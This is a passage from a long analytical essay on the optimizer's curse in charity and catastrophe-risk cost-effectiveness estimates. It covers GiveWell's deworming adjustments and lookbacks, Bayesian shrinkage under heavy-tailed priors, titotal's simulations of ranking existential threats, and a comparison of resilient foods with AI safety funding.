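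The method needs many programs. If the true correlation is 0.5, a 95 percent confidence interval typically runs from 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000 programs, from 0.17 to 0.73 with 30, and from −0.19 to 0.86 with 10. The method also fails if the two estimates of a program share a mistake. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 100, errors have a standard deviation of 200, and half of the error variance comes from assumptions that both analysts make. Their estimates will have a correlation of 0.6, although the correct weight for either one is 0.2.

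For catastrophes that have never happened, two teams could still estimate the same program's effect, and their disagreement would put a lower limit on the error. But they would probably use many of the same models and expert opinions, and no outcome would reveal the mistakes they shared. If a program halved a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would rise only from 90 to 95 percent, so a quiet period would be almost no evidence that the program worked. A stockpile or a plan for backup food can be fully tested only in a catastrophe.

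### Christian Smith's objection

Christian Smith was an analyst at GiveWell for two and a half years and was responsible for its main cost-effectiveness models for most of that time. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts the Bayesian remedy for organizations that have many past forecasts and precise measurements of what happened. He thinks it is unworkable for most of the choices that worry him, because nobody has rigorously measured most charitable programs and many of the causes are new.

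He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. It means replacing a hard problem with one that looks simple but turns out to be harder. Such proposals typically offer a simple method that would solve every case if we had something we usually lack, which here is a well-founded prior.

To show the difficulty, Christian Smith tries to estimate the chance that, in his lifetime, someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer. His first thought is 1 in 10,000, his second is 1 in 100, and he compromises on 1 in 1,000. He calls such figures hazy probabilities. Someone who multiplies several of them and then compares many causes will probably find some that look promising only because of ignorance or error.

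One way to get a prior without data is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. This works well if a friend is waiting at a coffee shop one block away and you don't know in which direction, since a wrong guess only means a longer walk. But suppose a vitamin has large benefits at one dose and a program gives three times as much. Asking someone who knows about vitamins is much better than assuming that the benefit is as likely to more than triple as to less than triple.

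Karnofsky proposes relying on intuition instead, which he believes draws on many kinds of past cases at once. Christian Smith also takes intuitions seriously, but doubts that they are priors. Anyone who could picture their prior distribution could put it into the formula, however poorly justified it was, yet Karnofsky says that such explicit calculations are rarely reasonable. Christian Smith would call this use of intuition critical thinking rather than a Bayesian adjustment.

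He offers no formula. He advises funders to distrust models in conditions where nobody has tested them, and to prefer programs that look good under several models. Bed nets qualify because trials found fewer deaths, malaria has tended to decline where people received nets, and other evidence supports the individual steps from killing mosquitoes to preventing infections. He also advises funders to consult experts, study the subjects they are least sure about, and support some projects with quick, measurable results to find out which models work. Since nobody can predict every important development, he recommends putting society in a good position to handle problems as they arise.

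### What his readers answered

In the online discussion of the essay, a reader defending Bayesian methods replied that every way of choosing depends on unproven assumptions. The reader thought a hazy probability differs from the probability of a coin toss mainly in how readily new evidence should change it, and that Bayesian theory can represent this difference. The reader also argued that the essay's advice had little to do with the curse. Someone who picked projects at random and only wanted to evaluate them accurately would not face the optimizer's curse, but would still benefit from several models and more knowledge. Counting the models that favor each program doesn't remove the curse, because the program with the highest count has probably been lucky too.

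Another reader used coins to show that a Bayesian with a bad prior can still suffer from the curse. In a version of this example, a gambler wants the coin that lands heads most often. She knows that one coin does so 75 percent of the time. Forty others are fair, but she doesn't know this and considers every frequency from 0 to 100 percent equally likely for each. She tosses each of these coins three times. By Bayes' rule, any coin that lands heads all three times has an expected frequency of 80 percent, so she prefers it to the 75 percent coin. There is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of the forty will land heads all three times, so she would be more likely to find the best coin by drawing one of the 41 at random.

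She could have discovered from her own tosses that her prior was wrong, though. If it were right, about ten of the forty coins would land heads on all three tosses, but typically only five do. She can notice the discrepancy because she knows how much luck affects three tosses. A funder that doesn't know the size of its errors can't check its prior in this way. This supports Christian Smith's argument, but only where data are missing.

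A GiveWell staff member also responded that GiveWell had looked for a way to adjust its models for the curse and found nothing promising, so it would keep questioning its research instead. For deworming, it had asked an adviser, David Roodman, to assess the evidence independently, and had funded studies that might prove its conclusions wrong.

### GiveWell's factor of 0.13

GiveWell still makes no general correction for the curse, because it believes that its skeptical adjustments to inputs already provide most of the protection it needs. In 2022 it held a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses, which drew 49 entries. Noah Haber's entry, "GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem", shared first place and won $20,000. Haber argued that noisy estimates can pass GiveWell's threshold by luck, so GiveWell's grants will tend to favor uncertain programs, and proposed ranking programs by a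 low percentile instead.

The best-known of these adjustments is the factor of 0.13 for deworming. An earlier version of the calculation shows how much such a factor depends on the prior. *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, written by a GiveWell analyst in 2018, starts from a measured increase of 0.143 in the logarithm of income, with a 90 percent interval from 0.045 to 0.233. It then uses other evidence to build a separate prior for each of three explanations of how deworming could raise income.

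The evidence on schooling was a gain of 0.15 school grades, with a 90 percent interval from −0.085 to 0.385. The analyst assumed that each additional grade raises income by 5 to 15 percent and combined the resulting prior with the measured effect on income. Doing the same for weight and cognition gave the following results.

| Explanation that supplies the prior | Estimated gain in income | Share of the measured effect that remains |
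|---|---|---|
| Weight gain | 0.54% | 4% |
| Better cognition | 2% | 14% |
| More schooling | 2.2% | 16% |

The analyst chose 16 percent, reasoning that only one explanation has to be true. That figure is too low if several explanations work together and too high if the schooling result was lucky. The analyst also based the priors on an initial assumption that all effect sizes were equally likely, because the analyst found it hard to say what else to expect.

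The charity evaluator SoGive derived its own estimate of this factor in *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), but the estimate is less independent than it seems because it used follow-ups to the same experiment and considered the same three explanations. Repeated surveys of the people in that experiment have been more informative. Over three successive rounds, the estimated gain in earnings fell from about 26 percent to 7 and then 4 percent. This could mean that the first result was lucky or that the benefit fades with time.

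titotal objects that GiveWell seems to evaluate each program in isolation and to ignore its own selection among them. If two programs go through the same scrutiny and one remains much more uncertain, GiveWell appears to treat the two final estimates as equally valid, which would favor the uncertain one. titotal is not sure of this point, and it doesn't hold if every input is a correct posterior, because selection then adds no bias. But the factor of 0.13 covers only the effect found in the trial. In a 2025 explanation of a deworming grant, GiveWell (2025) says that its model probably overestimates the value of continuing. The model assumes that without the funding, children's risk of infection would be as high as before deworming began, although in Kenya the share infected had fallen from 32 to 6 percent.

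titotal also thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction on top of the existing factor, and warns that a correction based on bad guesses could make the estimates worse. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, by a co-author of another contest entry, suggests estimating the uncertainty of every input, so that GiveWell could apply an explicit Bayesian adjustment to each program's final figure. This would supply a consistent measure of the error, at least for the factors in the model, but GiveWell would still need a prior.

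### What GiveWell has changed

After the contest, GiveWell promised to publish ranges as well as best guesses. For instance, it estimated that a grant for bed nets in Uganda would do 18 times as much good as giving people cash, with the middle half of the distribution running from 7 to 27 times. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, later acknowledged that GiveWell had not yet added such ranges to its main reports. He said it would add them but still didn't plan to base decisions on them. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants with an estimated value of at least 8 times its benchmark.

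According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell removed the programs from its list of top charities because their impact was too uncertain, although it still estimated that they were highly cost-effective. By 2025, GiveWell no longer considered deworming a priority and intended to reduce its funding, citing the staff time the grants required and its low confidence in the value of continued treatment. This is a penalty for uncertainty, but GiveWell applied it by judgment in one case rather than by a rule for all programs.

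### Which programs belong in the comparison

Even with good data on past programs, a funder has to decide which of them are similar enough to base the prior on. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A project to develop backup foods can be classed as a charity, a research project or a program against catastrophes, and each class suggests a different prior.

Suppose an analyst estimates that the project is worth 1,000 units per dollar, and the 90 percent interval for the error spans a factor of 1,000. The table shows how the shrinkage rule for lognormal values adjusts this estimate under three invented priors.

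| Programs that supply the prior | Median value | 90% interval spans | Weight of the estimate | Final median | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charities | 1 | 100 | 0.31 | 8.4 | 17 |
| Research projects | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 36 | 150 |
| Catastrophe programs | 10 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 100 | 300 |

The final means differ by a factor of about 18, even though every row uses the same estimate and error. A funder who could choose a well-measured program worth 50 units would reject the project under the first prior and accept it under the other two. The research prior has the lowest median but gives a higher result than the charity prior, because research projects in this example vary so much that a very high value is more believable.

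A funder could give each prior a one-third chance of being the right one. The final mean would then be about 270, close to the highest of the three means the priors give separately. Bayes' rule would raise the chance that the catastrophe prior is right from one-third to 85 percent, because estimates near 1,000 are much more common under that prior than under the others. The result would therefore depend mostly on the prior for the class of programs with the least evidence about true values.

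Mathematically, this weighted combination is the funder's prior, as Christian Smith's critics would say. But another funder could have equally good reasons to choose different weights or classes, and there may be no record that shows which funder is right.

### Comparing forecasts with results

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks," which compare what it expected from a grant with what it later believes happened. The first two appear in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), and three more appear in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

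| Grant | Expected | Later estimate | Later ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination incentives, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | half of people use them | about a sixth | 0.3 |
| Bed nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | 25% fewer child deaths | about the same | 1 |
| Help with supplying amoxicillin, Tanzania | cost-effectiveness as modeled | about the same | 1 |

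The vaccination program reached each child for about $20 instead of $40. In the vitamin A program, new data showed that fewer children were deficient and that more would have received supplements anyway. On a logarithmic scale, later estimates typically differ from forecasts by a factor of about 2.5. The geometric mean of the ratios of later estimate to forecast is about two thirds. The optimizer's curse predicts a ratio below one, but with five grants this could easily be chance.

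The true errors are probably larger than 2.5-fold because the later estimates reuse parts of the original models. For the vaccination program, GiveWell had no new trial of the effect on deaths and extrapolated from an older one. The later estimates can also contain mistakes. Twelve days after publishing its first lookbacks, GiveWell found an error and raised its estimate for all its vaccination grants to this organization from about 27,000 deaths averted to about 45,000.

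The chlorine dispensers show why a second measurement should come from different people. The charity Evidence Action regularly checked how many households had chlorine in their water. A separate study in some of the same areas of Kenya found much lower use, but its villages and methods differed, so the reason for the gap was unclear. GiveWell then paid an outside group to follow the charity's own protocol in the same places. It concluded that the charity's data collectors had departed from the protocol, mainly in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests. Three or four such biases, multiplied together, explained most of the gap. A second survey by the same staff would probably have had the same biases.

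For the bed nets, GiveWell used survey data to compare children born just before a distribution with those born just after. This let it estimate the effect on deaths without relying on the old trials in its model. Such checks are easier if a funder plans for them at the start. GiveWell directed about $10 million to a deworming program in India from 2013 onward, but its *Lookback* (2026) found the impact hard to measure because nobody had funded baseline surveys of how many children were receiving treatment.

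With enough grants, a funder could estimate the shrinkage weight directly by plotting measured results against forecasts. If true values and errors follow bell curves, the slope of the best-fitting line is the weight. Choosing grants by their forecasts doesn't distort the slope, so a record of funded grants is enough, provided the errors in the later measurements are independent of those in the forecasts. But grants that passed the same threshold have similar forecasts, so it takes many of them to estimate the slope accurately.

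Funders of catastrophe programs can make this comparison for some of the steps that lead to the final benefit, but not for the benefit itself. With its 2025 deworming grant, GiveWell recorded a 65 percent chance that Kenya's government would pay for some deworming activities in 2028 if outside support ended. A funder of backup foods could record similar forecasts of what a pilot factory will cost, how much food it will produce, and whether governments will adopt the plans. After a few dozen forecasts, it would know roughly how far to trust its analysts on those factors, though not on the yearly probability of nuclear war.

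## Whether true values vary more than the errors do

A funder that can't specify an exact prior may still have evidence about how often very high values and very large errors occur. A program with an exceptional estimate usually is exceptional if such programs are more common than huge errors, but the estimate is usually wrong if huge errors are more common.

The table below gives the average true value for a given estimate in three cases. True values and errors both center on zero, and most of each lie within a unit or two of it. In the first case, both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the last two columns, either the true values or the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has such heavy tails that one value in 16 is more than 10 units from the center.

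| Estimate | Both follow bell curves | Heavy-tailed true values | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed true values, the expected true value behind an estimate of 10 is close to 10. Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, prove a general version of this result. If true values have power-law tails and errors follow a bell curve, the gap between the estimate and the posterior mean shrinks toward zero as the estimate grows. With heavy-tailed errors instead, an estimate of 10 implies a lower expected true value than an estimate of 2. Karnofsky found a similar decline for Pascal's mugger by assuming that the error grows with the claim.

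The curve can also fall if some estimates are much less reliable than others and the funder doesn't know which. Suppose the evaluator in titotal's earlier simulation couldn't tell the grounded programs from the speculative ones. A program with an estimate of 225 would save 86 lives on average, but one with an estimate of 335 would save only 80, because such a high estimate probably belongs to a speculative program. Denrell and Liu found in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2012 that top performers can be less skilled on average than people slightly below them when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found a similar reversal in a model where performance is skill plus noise. The average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

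### The discount under a power law

Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates usually multiply, so tails have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. The essay *on priors* considers two shapes for the true values of charitable programs, the lognormal and the Pareto distribution, because many programs seem to do little good per dollar and a few do a great deal. The Pareto distribution is a power law with a lower cutoff. Above that cutoff, the number of programs exceeding a given value falls by a factor of 10^a when the value rises tenfold, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 1, a tenth as many programs exceed 1,000 units as exceed 100, and if a is 2, a hundredth as many do.

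Let v be the natural logarithm of the true value and y the natural logarithm of the estimate. The error in y follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the estimate is off by a lognormal factor. Under a power law, the prior density of v falls off as exp(−a × v). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the estimate:

exp(−a × v) × exp(−(y − v)² ÷ 2σ²).

Completing the square turns this into a bell curve with its center at y − aσ² and a standard deviation of σ. Converting back from logarithms gives

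median true value = estimate × exp(−aσ²),

mean true value = estimate × exp(−(a − ½)σ²).

The discount is the same factor for every estimate, however high. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the same pattern on an ordinary scale for a Laplace prior, whose density also falls off exponentially. For large estimates, the posterior mean stays a fixed distance below the estimate.

| 90% interval of the error spans | σ | Divide the estimate by, for the median (a = 1) | For the mean (a = 1) | For the median (a = 2) |
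|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 82 | 9.1 | 6,700 |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | 2,500 | 50 | 6.4 million |

Under a lognormal prior, higher estimates shrink by a larger factor. At a shrinkage weight of 0.5, an estimate of 1,000 times the prior median shrinks by a factor of 32, and one of a million times the median shrinks by a factor of 1,000. Under a power law, both would shrink by the same factor. A funder who accepts a power law with a = 1 can therefore prefer a speculative program to a grounded one if the speculative program's estimate is high enough. If the errors span a factor of 1,000 for the speculative program and 10 for the grounded one, the speculative estimate has to be about 50 times as high for the posterior medians to be equal, but only about seven times as high for the posterior means to be equal.

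These factors apply only to estimates far above the lower cutoff, because no true value can be below it. The formula is accurate when the estimate is at least exp(aσ² + 2σ) times the cutoff. With a = 1, that is about 120 times the cutoff if errors span a factor of 100, and about 5,500 times if they span a factor of 1,000. Below that level, the cutoff limits the discount, and lower estimates give less information about the program. So a heavy-tailed prior doesn't guarantee that the highest estimate on a list is mostly real, because the errors can be so wide that no estimate reaches the range where the tail of true values matters.

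### Shulman's objection to bell-shaped priors

Carl Shulman raised the problem of tails in response to Karnofsky's August 2011 GiveWell essay. He agreed that people should combine estimates with a prior, but he objected to the bell curves in Karnofsky's examples. If the average charity is worth zero, such a prior gives a charity about a 1 in 10³⁷ chance of being at least ten times as good as one at the 90th percentile. Yet vaccination seems to have done many times better than that. Someone later summarized his view as showing that GiveWell would have opposed eradicating smallpox had it existed a century ago. Shulman replied that he objected to the example priors, which he thought history had refuted.

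Shulman also offered a "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity could have a long and prosperous future, some ways of averting catastrophes must do enormous good per dollar. A bell-shaped prior implies that no program can do that much good, and therefore that humanity has almost no chance of such a future. It would be strange to infer this from a prior about charities. He acknowledged that the problem was less severe with a lognormal prior.

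Karnofsky answered that his argument did not depend on the bell curve and that a lognormal distribution would fit it easily. The shrinkage formula does work on logarithms, but the shape of the distribution greatly affects how plausible an exceptional program is. If true values are lognormal and their 90 percent interval spans a factor of 100, about 1 program in 580 is more than ten times as good as one at the 90th percentile, and about 1 in 4 billion is more than 1,000 times as good. Under a power law with a = 1, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Past successes such as vaccines rule out the bell curve but can't easily distinguish between the other two, because these differ most at extreme values, where there are hardly any examples.

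The two men also disagreed about what the prior should describe. Other readers had objected that neither a bell curve nor a lognormal represents extinction prevention well, because it either succeeds or fails. Karnofsky replied that his prior described the expected value of a person's actions, not their outcomes. An action with a tiny chance of an immense benefit can have an ordinary expected value. Shulman again pointed to the long-term effects of ordinary programs. If vaccinating children slightly improves humanity's prospects, it could be a billion times less cost-effective than work aimed directly at preventing extinction, but probably not 10²⁰ times less. Another participant noted that such effects would weaken the Doomsday Argument, because ordinary programs would then also get some of their value from the long future.

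Another reader doubted that any of this solved the problem of Pascal's mugger. Some philosophers and computer scientists favor priors that give more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Physical laws that allow immense payoffs take hardly more words to state than laws that allow only small ones, so these priors have very heavy tails.

### Measured tails in online experiments

Technology companies have run enough randomized experiments to measure the tails of the distribution of true effects. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They estimated that the true effects followed a Student's t distribution with between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom. Such a distribution has infinite variance, and its tails are nearly as heavy as those of the Cauchy distribution.

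*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the typical true effect at Bing was around 0.003 percent of a performance measure. The standard error of an experiment with 20 million users was about 0.022 percent, seven times as large, so most of the variation among ordinary results was noise. But a high enough result was probably real, because the true effects had fatter tails than the noise, which followed a bell curve.

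| Measured gain | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true gain, bell-curve prior with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.06% |

The first two figures in the middle column come from the thresholds that Azevedo and colleagues calculated for adopting a feature, and the third comes from Kulkarni and colleagues' formula. Raising the measured gain by half, from 0.054 to 0.081 percent, multiplies the expected true gain by five. The bell-curve prior keeps about 40 percent of every result, which is too much for ordinary results and too little for outliers. Azevedo and colleagues cite similar evidence of heavy tails from Facebook and eBay, and Mudd and colleagues found that a bell-curve prior shrank the best results at Meta too much.

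The tails also affect how a company should search for good ideas. According to *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a few large experiments are best when the tails are moderate, but many small ones are better when most of the gain comes from rare, large successes. In the 2018 version, the dividing line is a power-law exponent of about 3. When the tails are heavier than that, even a small test can detect the largest effects, which account for most of the value. By this reasoning, a foundation that believes in rare, outstanding programs should examine many briefly before studying a few in depth.

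Other experiments in the same industry were less encouraging. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight large replications of design changes that had reportedly improved websites. All eight effects were substantially smaller than claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that many of the original tests were too small to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect. True effects may well have had heavy tails here too, but a success reported from a small test was usually not one of the unusually large effects.

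Bing's results are good evidence that true values can have heavy tails, even for small changes to one mature product. Charitable programs probably vary at least as much in proportion. But Bing's errors followed a bell curve because each experiment had millions of users, and an analyst who multiplies guesses can't assume that the errors will follow one.

### Portfolios and shared errors

In March 2026, titotal published experiments that varied the assumptions of the earlier simulation. In the basic version, all 30 charities had the larger errors, with a standard deviation of 200 lives per million dollars. Giving the true values heavier tails weakened the curse, and with very heavy tails the top estimate was close to correct, because a clearly outstanding charity can stay ahead of the others despite ordinary errors. Making the true values lopsided, so that few charities did harm, changed little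 because the high end of the distribution kept its shape.

Lowering every estimate is a poor remedy. To cancel the overestimate of the top charity, an evaluator would have to underestimate every charity by about 350 lives on average, which is more than the best of them really saves. The top charity's estimate would then be right, but nearly all the others would be far too low and the ranking would be unchanged.

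Better research can change which charity a funder chooses, as well as the forecast of its value. In the simulation, reducing the errors from 200 to 50 raised the true value of the top-ranked charity from 85 to 181 lives per million dollars. A funder with $100 million would therefore do better to spend up to $53 million on that research than to donate everything based on the noisy estimates. The $53 million figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it shows how much more a funder can gain from improving estimates than from correctly discounting bad ones.

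When estimates are equally noisy, a funder who distrusts the ranking and spreads the money over several charities gets a more accurate forecast but saves fewer lives. Dividing the money equally among the top three charities, rather than giving it all to the first, lowers the average estimate from 457 lives to about 375 and the lives saved from 91 to about 75. titotal also found that portfolios did worse when the errors varied smoothly from charity to charity. A small portfolio helped in one case, where one charity was ten times as uncertain as the rest without the funder knowing, and often ranked first for that reason.

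Readers who discussed these results gave two other reasons to diversify, neither of which depends on the optimizer's curse. If each additional dollar for a program does less good than the one before, a large funder should support several programs even when it trusts its ranking. One reader added that applicants who know a funder will give everything to the top estimate have a strong incentive to supply misleading information, and that dividing the money weakens this incentive.

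Errors shared by several estimates harm the ranking less than independent errors do. If half of the error variance is common to all the charities, the top-ranked charity saves about 118 lives instead of 91, and its expected disappointment falls from 365 to about 235. Similar true values have the opposite effect, because there is less to gain from ranking and error makes up more of the difference between estimates.

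Shared errors are more dangerous when they affect only one group of interventions. An overestimate of malaria deaths in Uganda raises the estimates for both bed nets and malaria vaccines there. The order of those two may not change, but both can move ahead of cash transfers. Adding more malaria programs to the ranking would not reveal the mistake.

### Ranking threats to humanity

titotal then applied the argument to lists of existential threats, such as the one in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. The model has 100 threats, whose true probabilities of causing human extinction follow a power law with a = 1 and a lower cutoff of 1 in 10 million. A researcher estimates each probability, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In other words, about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100.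 titotal based this figure on surveys in which experts and forecasters gave answers that differed by many orders of magnitude.

In the median simulation, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64 percent and a true probability of 0.00002 percent.

The size of the errors explains nearly all of this. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which here is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The true probabilities have a standard deviation of only about 0.43 orders of magnitude, so they account for less than 5 percent of the variance of the estimates on a logarithmic scale. The winner therefore nearly always has one of the largest errors, though not always the largest. With ten threats, the largest error is typically about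 1.54 standard deviations, or three orders of magnitude, which matches the overestimate of about 1,000 times that titotal found.

With errors this wide, we can't assume the top estimate is mostly real, even though a power law has a heavier tail than a lognormal distribution. The constant discount is a factor of 1.6 billion, and it applies only to estimates more than ten trillion times the cutoff. Even a probability of 100 percent is only ten million times the cutoff, so the whole list is in the range where an estimate provides little information about the threat. If the standard deviation of the errors were half an order of magnitude, the discount would be a factor of about 4.

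The median also exaggerates the overestimate for someone deciding what to do. Suppose the estimate for a threat is 1 percent. Under the model's assumptions, the true probability is probably below 1 in a million, but it has a small chance of being much higher. The expected probability is therefore about 1 in 85,000, and the estimate is about 850 times that. This is still a drastic correction, but much smaller than the factor of 60,000 based on the median.

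In another version, 50 of the threats were "grounded", with errors that had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and 50 were "speculative", with a standard deviation of two. Typically, the top speculative threat seemed 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was really about four times as dangerous. The largest of 50 errors is about 2.25 standard deviations, which is 2.25 orders of magnitude in the grounded group and 4.5 in the speculative group. The difference is a factor of about 178. titotal notes that Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, a smaller gap than error alone produced in the simulation. titotal adds that whether Ord should reverse the order depends on how certain he is of each figure.

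### What the model leaves out

Critics replied that the model almost excludes serious threats by assumption. Each of the 100 threats has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a true probability above 1 percent, so the chance that any of them does is only about 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks that engineered pandemics or AI could easily pose a risk that high would reject this prior before seeing an estimate. Raising the cutoff a hundredfold would increase the chance to about 10 percent, but the top estimates would then often exceed 100 percent, unlike those in any published list. Getting a plausible list that includes serious threats requires assuming smaller errors or a heavier tail. titotal tried a heavier tail (a = 0.5) and found that it reduced the overestimate noticeably, but not by very much.

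The critics also objected that the model uses no evidence about particular threats. In the model, each threat is a random draw with a single noisy estimate. titotal answers that ranking first on a noisy list is evidence of an overestimate. But the ranking adds no information for someone who already has the right prior and all the estimates. The huge correction comes from the prior and the size of the errors, and evidence about how pathogens spread or how AI systems behave could change both.

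How much that evidence helps depends on how many of the judgments are independent. Averaging four independent estimates, each with an error of two orders of magnitude, would reduce the error to one order of magnitude, and averaging sixteen would reduce it to half an order. One critic argued that many people had identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked threats, and that observed cyber capabilities and signs of misaligned behavior have since supported them. titotal believes that a small, closely connected community passed its early estimates on to later researchers, so their agreement is weak evidence. In a forecasting tournament that titotal cites, participants had financial incentives to persuade one another, yet few changed their minds about such risks. This is evidence that debate doesn't remove the errors, but it doesn't show where the agreement came from.

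titotal concedes that nobody can check the model against known probabilities of extinction and that the power law is its weakest assumption. Earthquakes, wars and asteroid impacts roughly follow power laws, but those compare large and small events of one kind, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. It also omits shared errors, which would probably weaken the curse. With few threats, smaller errors, a very heavy tail and a strong bias toward low estimates, titotal could make the overestimate disappear. A bias alone was not enough: when the researcher underestimated every threat by a factor of 1,000 on average, the top one was still overestimated by an order of magnitude. titotal also says that people should still guard against these threats, because a disaster can be terrible without killing everyone.

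### Evidence that could decide the question

A defender of expected value would need two things to justify acting on very high estimates: measured results showing that some programs like those on the list did far better than the rest, and evidence that the analysts' errors are too small to explain the top estimates. A skeptic would need to show that such estimates are often wrong by orders of magnitude, or that a few gross mistakes account for most of the highest ones.

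Plotting measured results against forecasts can reveal the shrinkage weight, and on logarithmic axes the plot could also separate these possibilities. If true values follow a power law and errors are lognormal, the points at the high end will scatter around a line parallel to the diagonal and a fixed distance below it. If both are lognormal, the line will be flatter than the diagonal everywhere. If the errors have the heavier tail, the line will level off or turn down among the highest estimates. The two sides differ most about those estimates, but a typical record contains very few of them.

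Nobody can draw this graph for extinction risks. titotal suggests asking a research group to rank similar events whose true probabilities are known, then checking whether it overestimates its top choices as badly as the model predicts. If it overestimates them by less, the group would have evidence that its errors are smaller than two orders of magnitude, at least on questions of that kind.

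## What the published comparisons of disaster resilience and AI safety found

In two papers, four researchers estimate how much of humanity's future value a dollar preserves when spent on disaster preparation and when spent on AI safety. The 2022 paper by Denkenberger and colleagues is about resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Examples are mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Three of the four researchers are associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches these foods.

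The paper contains two versions of the resilient-food model, with the same structure but different inputs. The survey version takes its inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes and from Denkenberger's earlier work. Anders Sandberg, Denkenberger's co-author, chose the inputs for the expert version. Both versions use the same model of AI safety. Most inputs have lognormal distributions, and several probabilities have beta distributions. For each version, a computer drew 32,000 sets of inputs and calculated the value per dollar for each.

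### From nuclear war to value per dollar

The table shows the average inputs for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's future value lost in a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
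| Benefit lost because a backup plan makes war likelier or worse | 4% | 0.4% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |

The chance of war in the survey version is based on a 2013 study of how either country might launch its missiles after a false alarm. It implied a risk of about 2 percent a year. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered this to 0.8 percent because 47 years had passed without such a war. The average falls further, to 0.6 percent, because the model assumes the peace continues. The figure leaves out deliberate attacks and wars involving China, so the true risk could be higher.

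Multiplying the averages in the survey version gives a 12 percent chance of war while the preparation is useful. The preparation would then preserve 12% × 42% × 30% × 96%, or about 1.5 percent of the future's value, which is 0.018 percent per million dollars. The same calculation for the expert version gives 0.013 percent per million dollars. Sandberg expected a war to do much less lasting damage, but he assumed a cheaper program that would stay useful almost four times as long.

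Resilient foods could also help in smaller disasters that suddenly cut the world's food production by about 10 percent, such as a regional nuclear war or crop failures on several continents. In the survey version, such a shortfall has a 3 percent chance each year and destroys 13 percent of the future's value on average, because it could lead to a larger war. When the averages are multiplied, these smaller disasters account for more than half of the program's value and bring the total to about 0.047 percent per million dollars. Sandberg put the lasting damage from a 10 percent shortfall at 0.03 percent, so these disasters add almost nothing to the program's value in the expert version.

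### From AI risk to one more researcher

The AI safety model, adapted from work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, starts with the risk that AI destroys humanity's potential. One method multiplies a 16 percent risk of existential catastrophe from any cause over the next 100 years by AI's share of that risk, 26 percent. A second method directly estimates the AI risk at 8 percent. The first method gets two thirds of the weight, so the combined risk is about 5.4 percent.

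The model then estimates what one more researcher would achieve. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3 percent of the bad outcomes, or 0.006 percent for each of the 500 additional researchers. The first of them achieves about 1.4 times the average, because the model assumes that each addition helps less than the one before. A person who joins now also attracts others, which multiplies the effect by 2.3. One new researcher therefore averts about 0.019 percent of the AI risk, which saves 0.001 percent of the future's value.

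At $6 million per researcher's career, AI safety preserves about 0.00017 percent of the future's value per million dollars. The calculation is for money added after the field has spent $3 billion, the cost of 500 such careers.

The least certain step is estimating what share of the bad outcomes doubling the research would prevent. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 10 percent, and no experiment supports any figure within it.

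### How often resilient foods win

For resilient foods, the 90 percent interval for value per dollar spans a factor of about 1,000 in the survey version and 30 in the expert version, compared with 500 for AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues report the ratio of the two interventions' mean values per dollar and the chance that resilient foods are the better use of money.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey: ratio of means | Survey: chance of being better | Expert: ratio of means | Expert: chance of being better |
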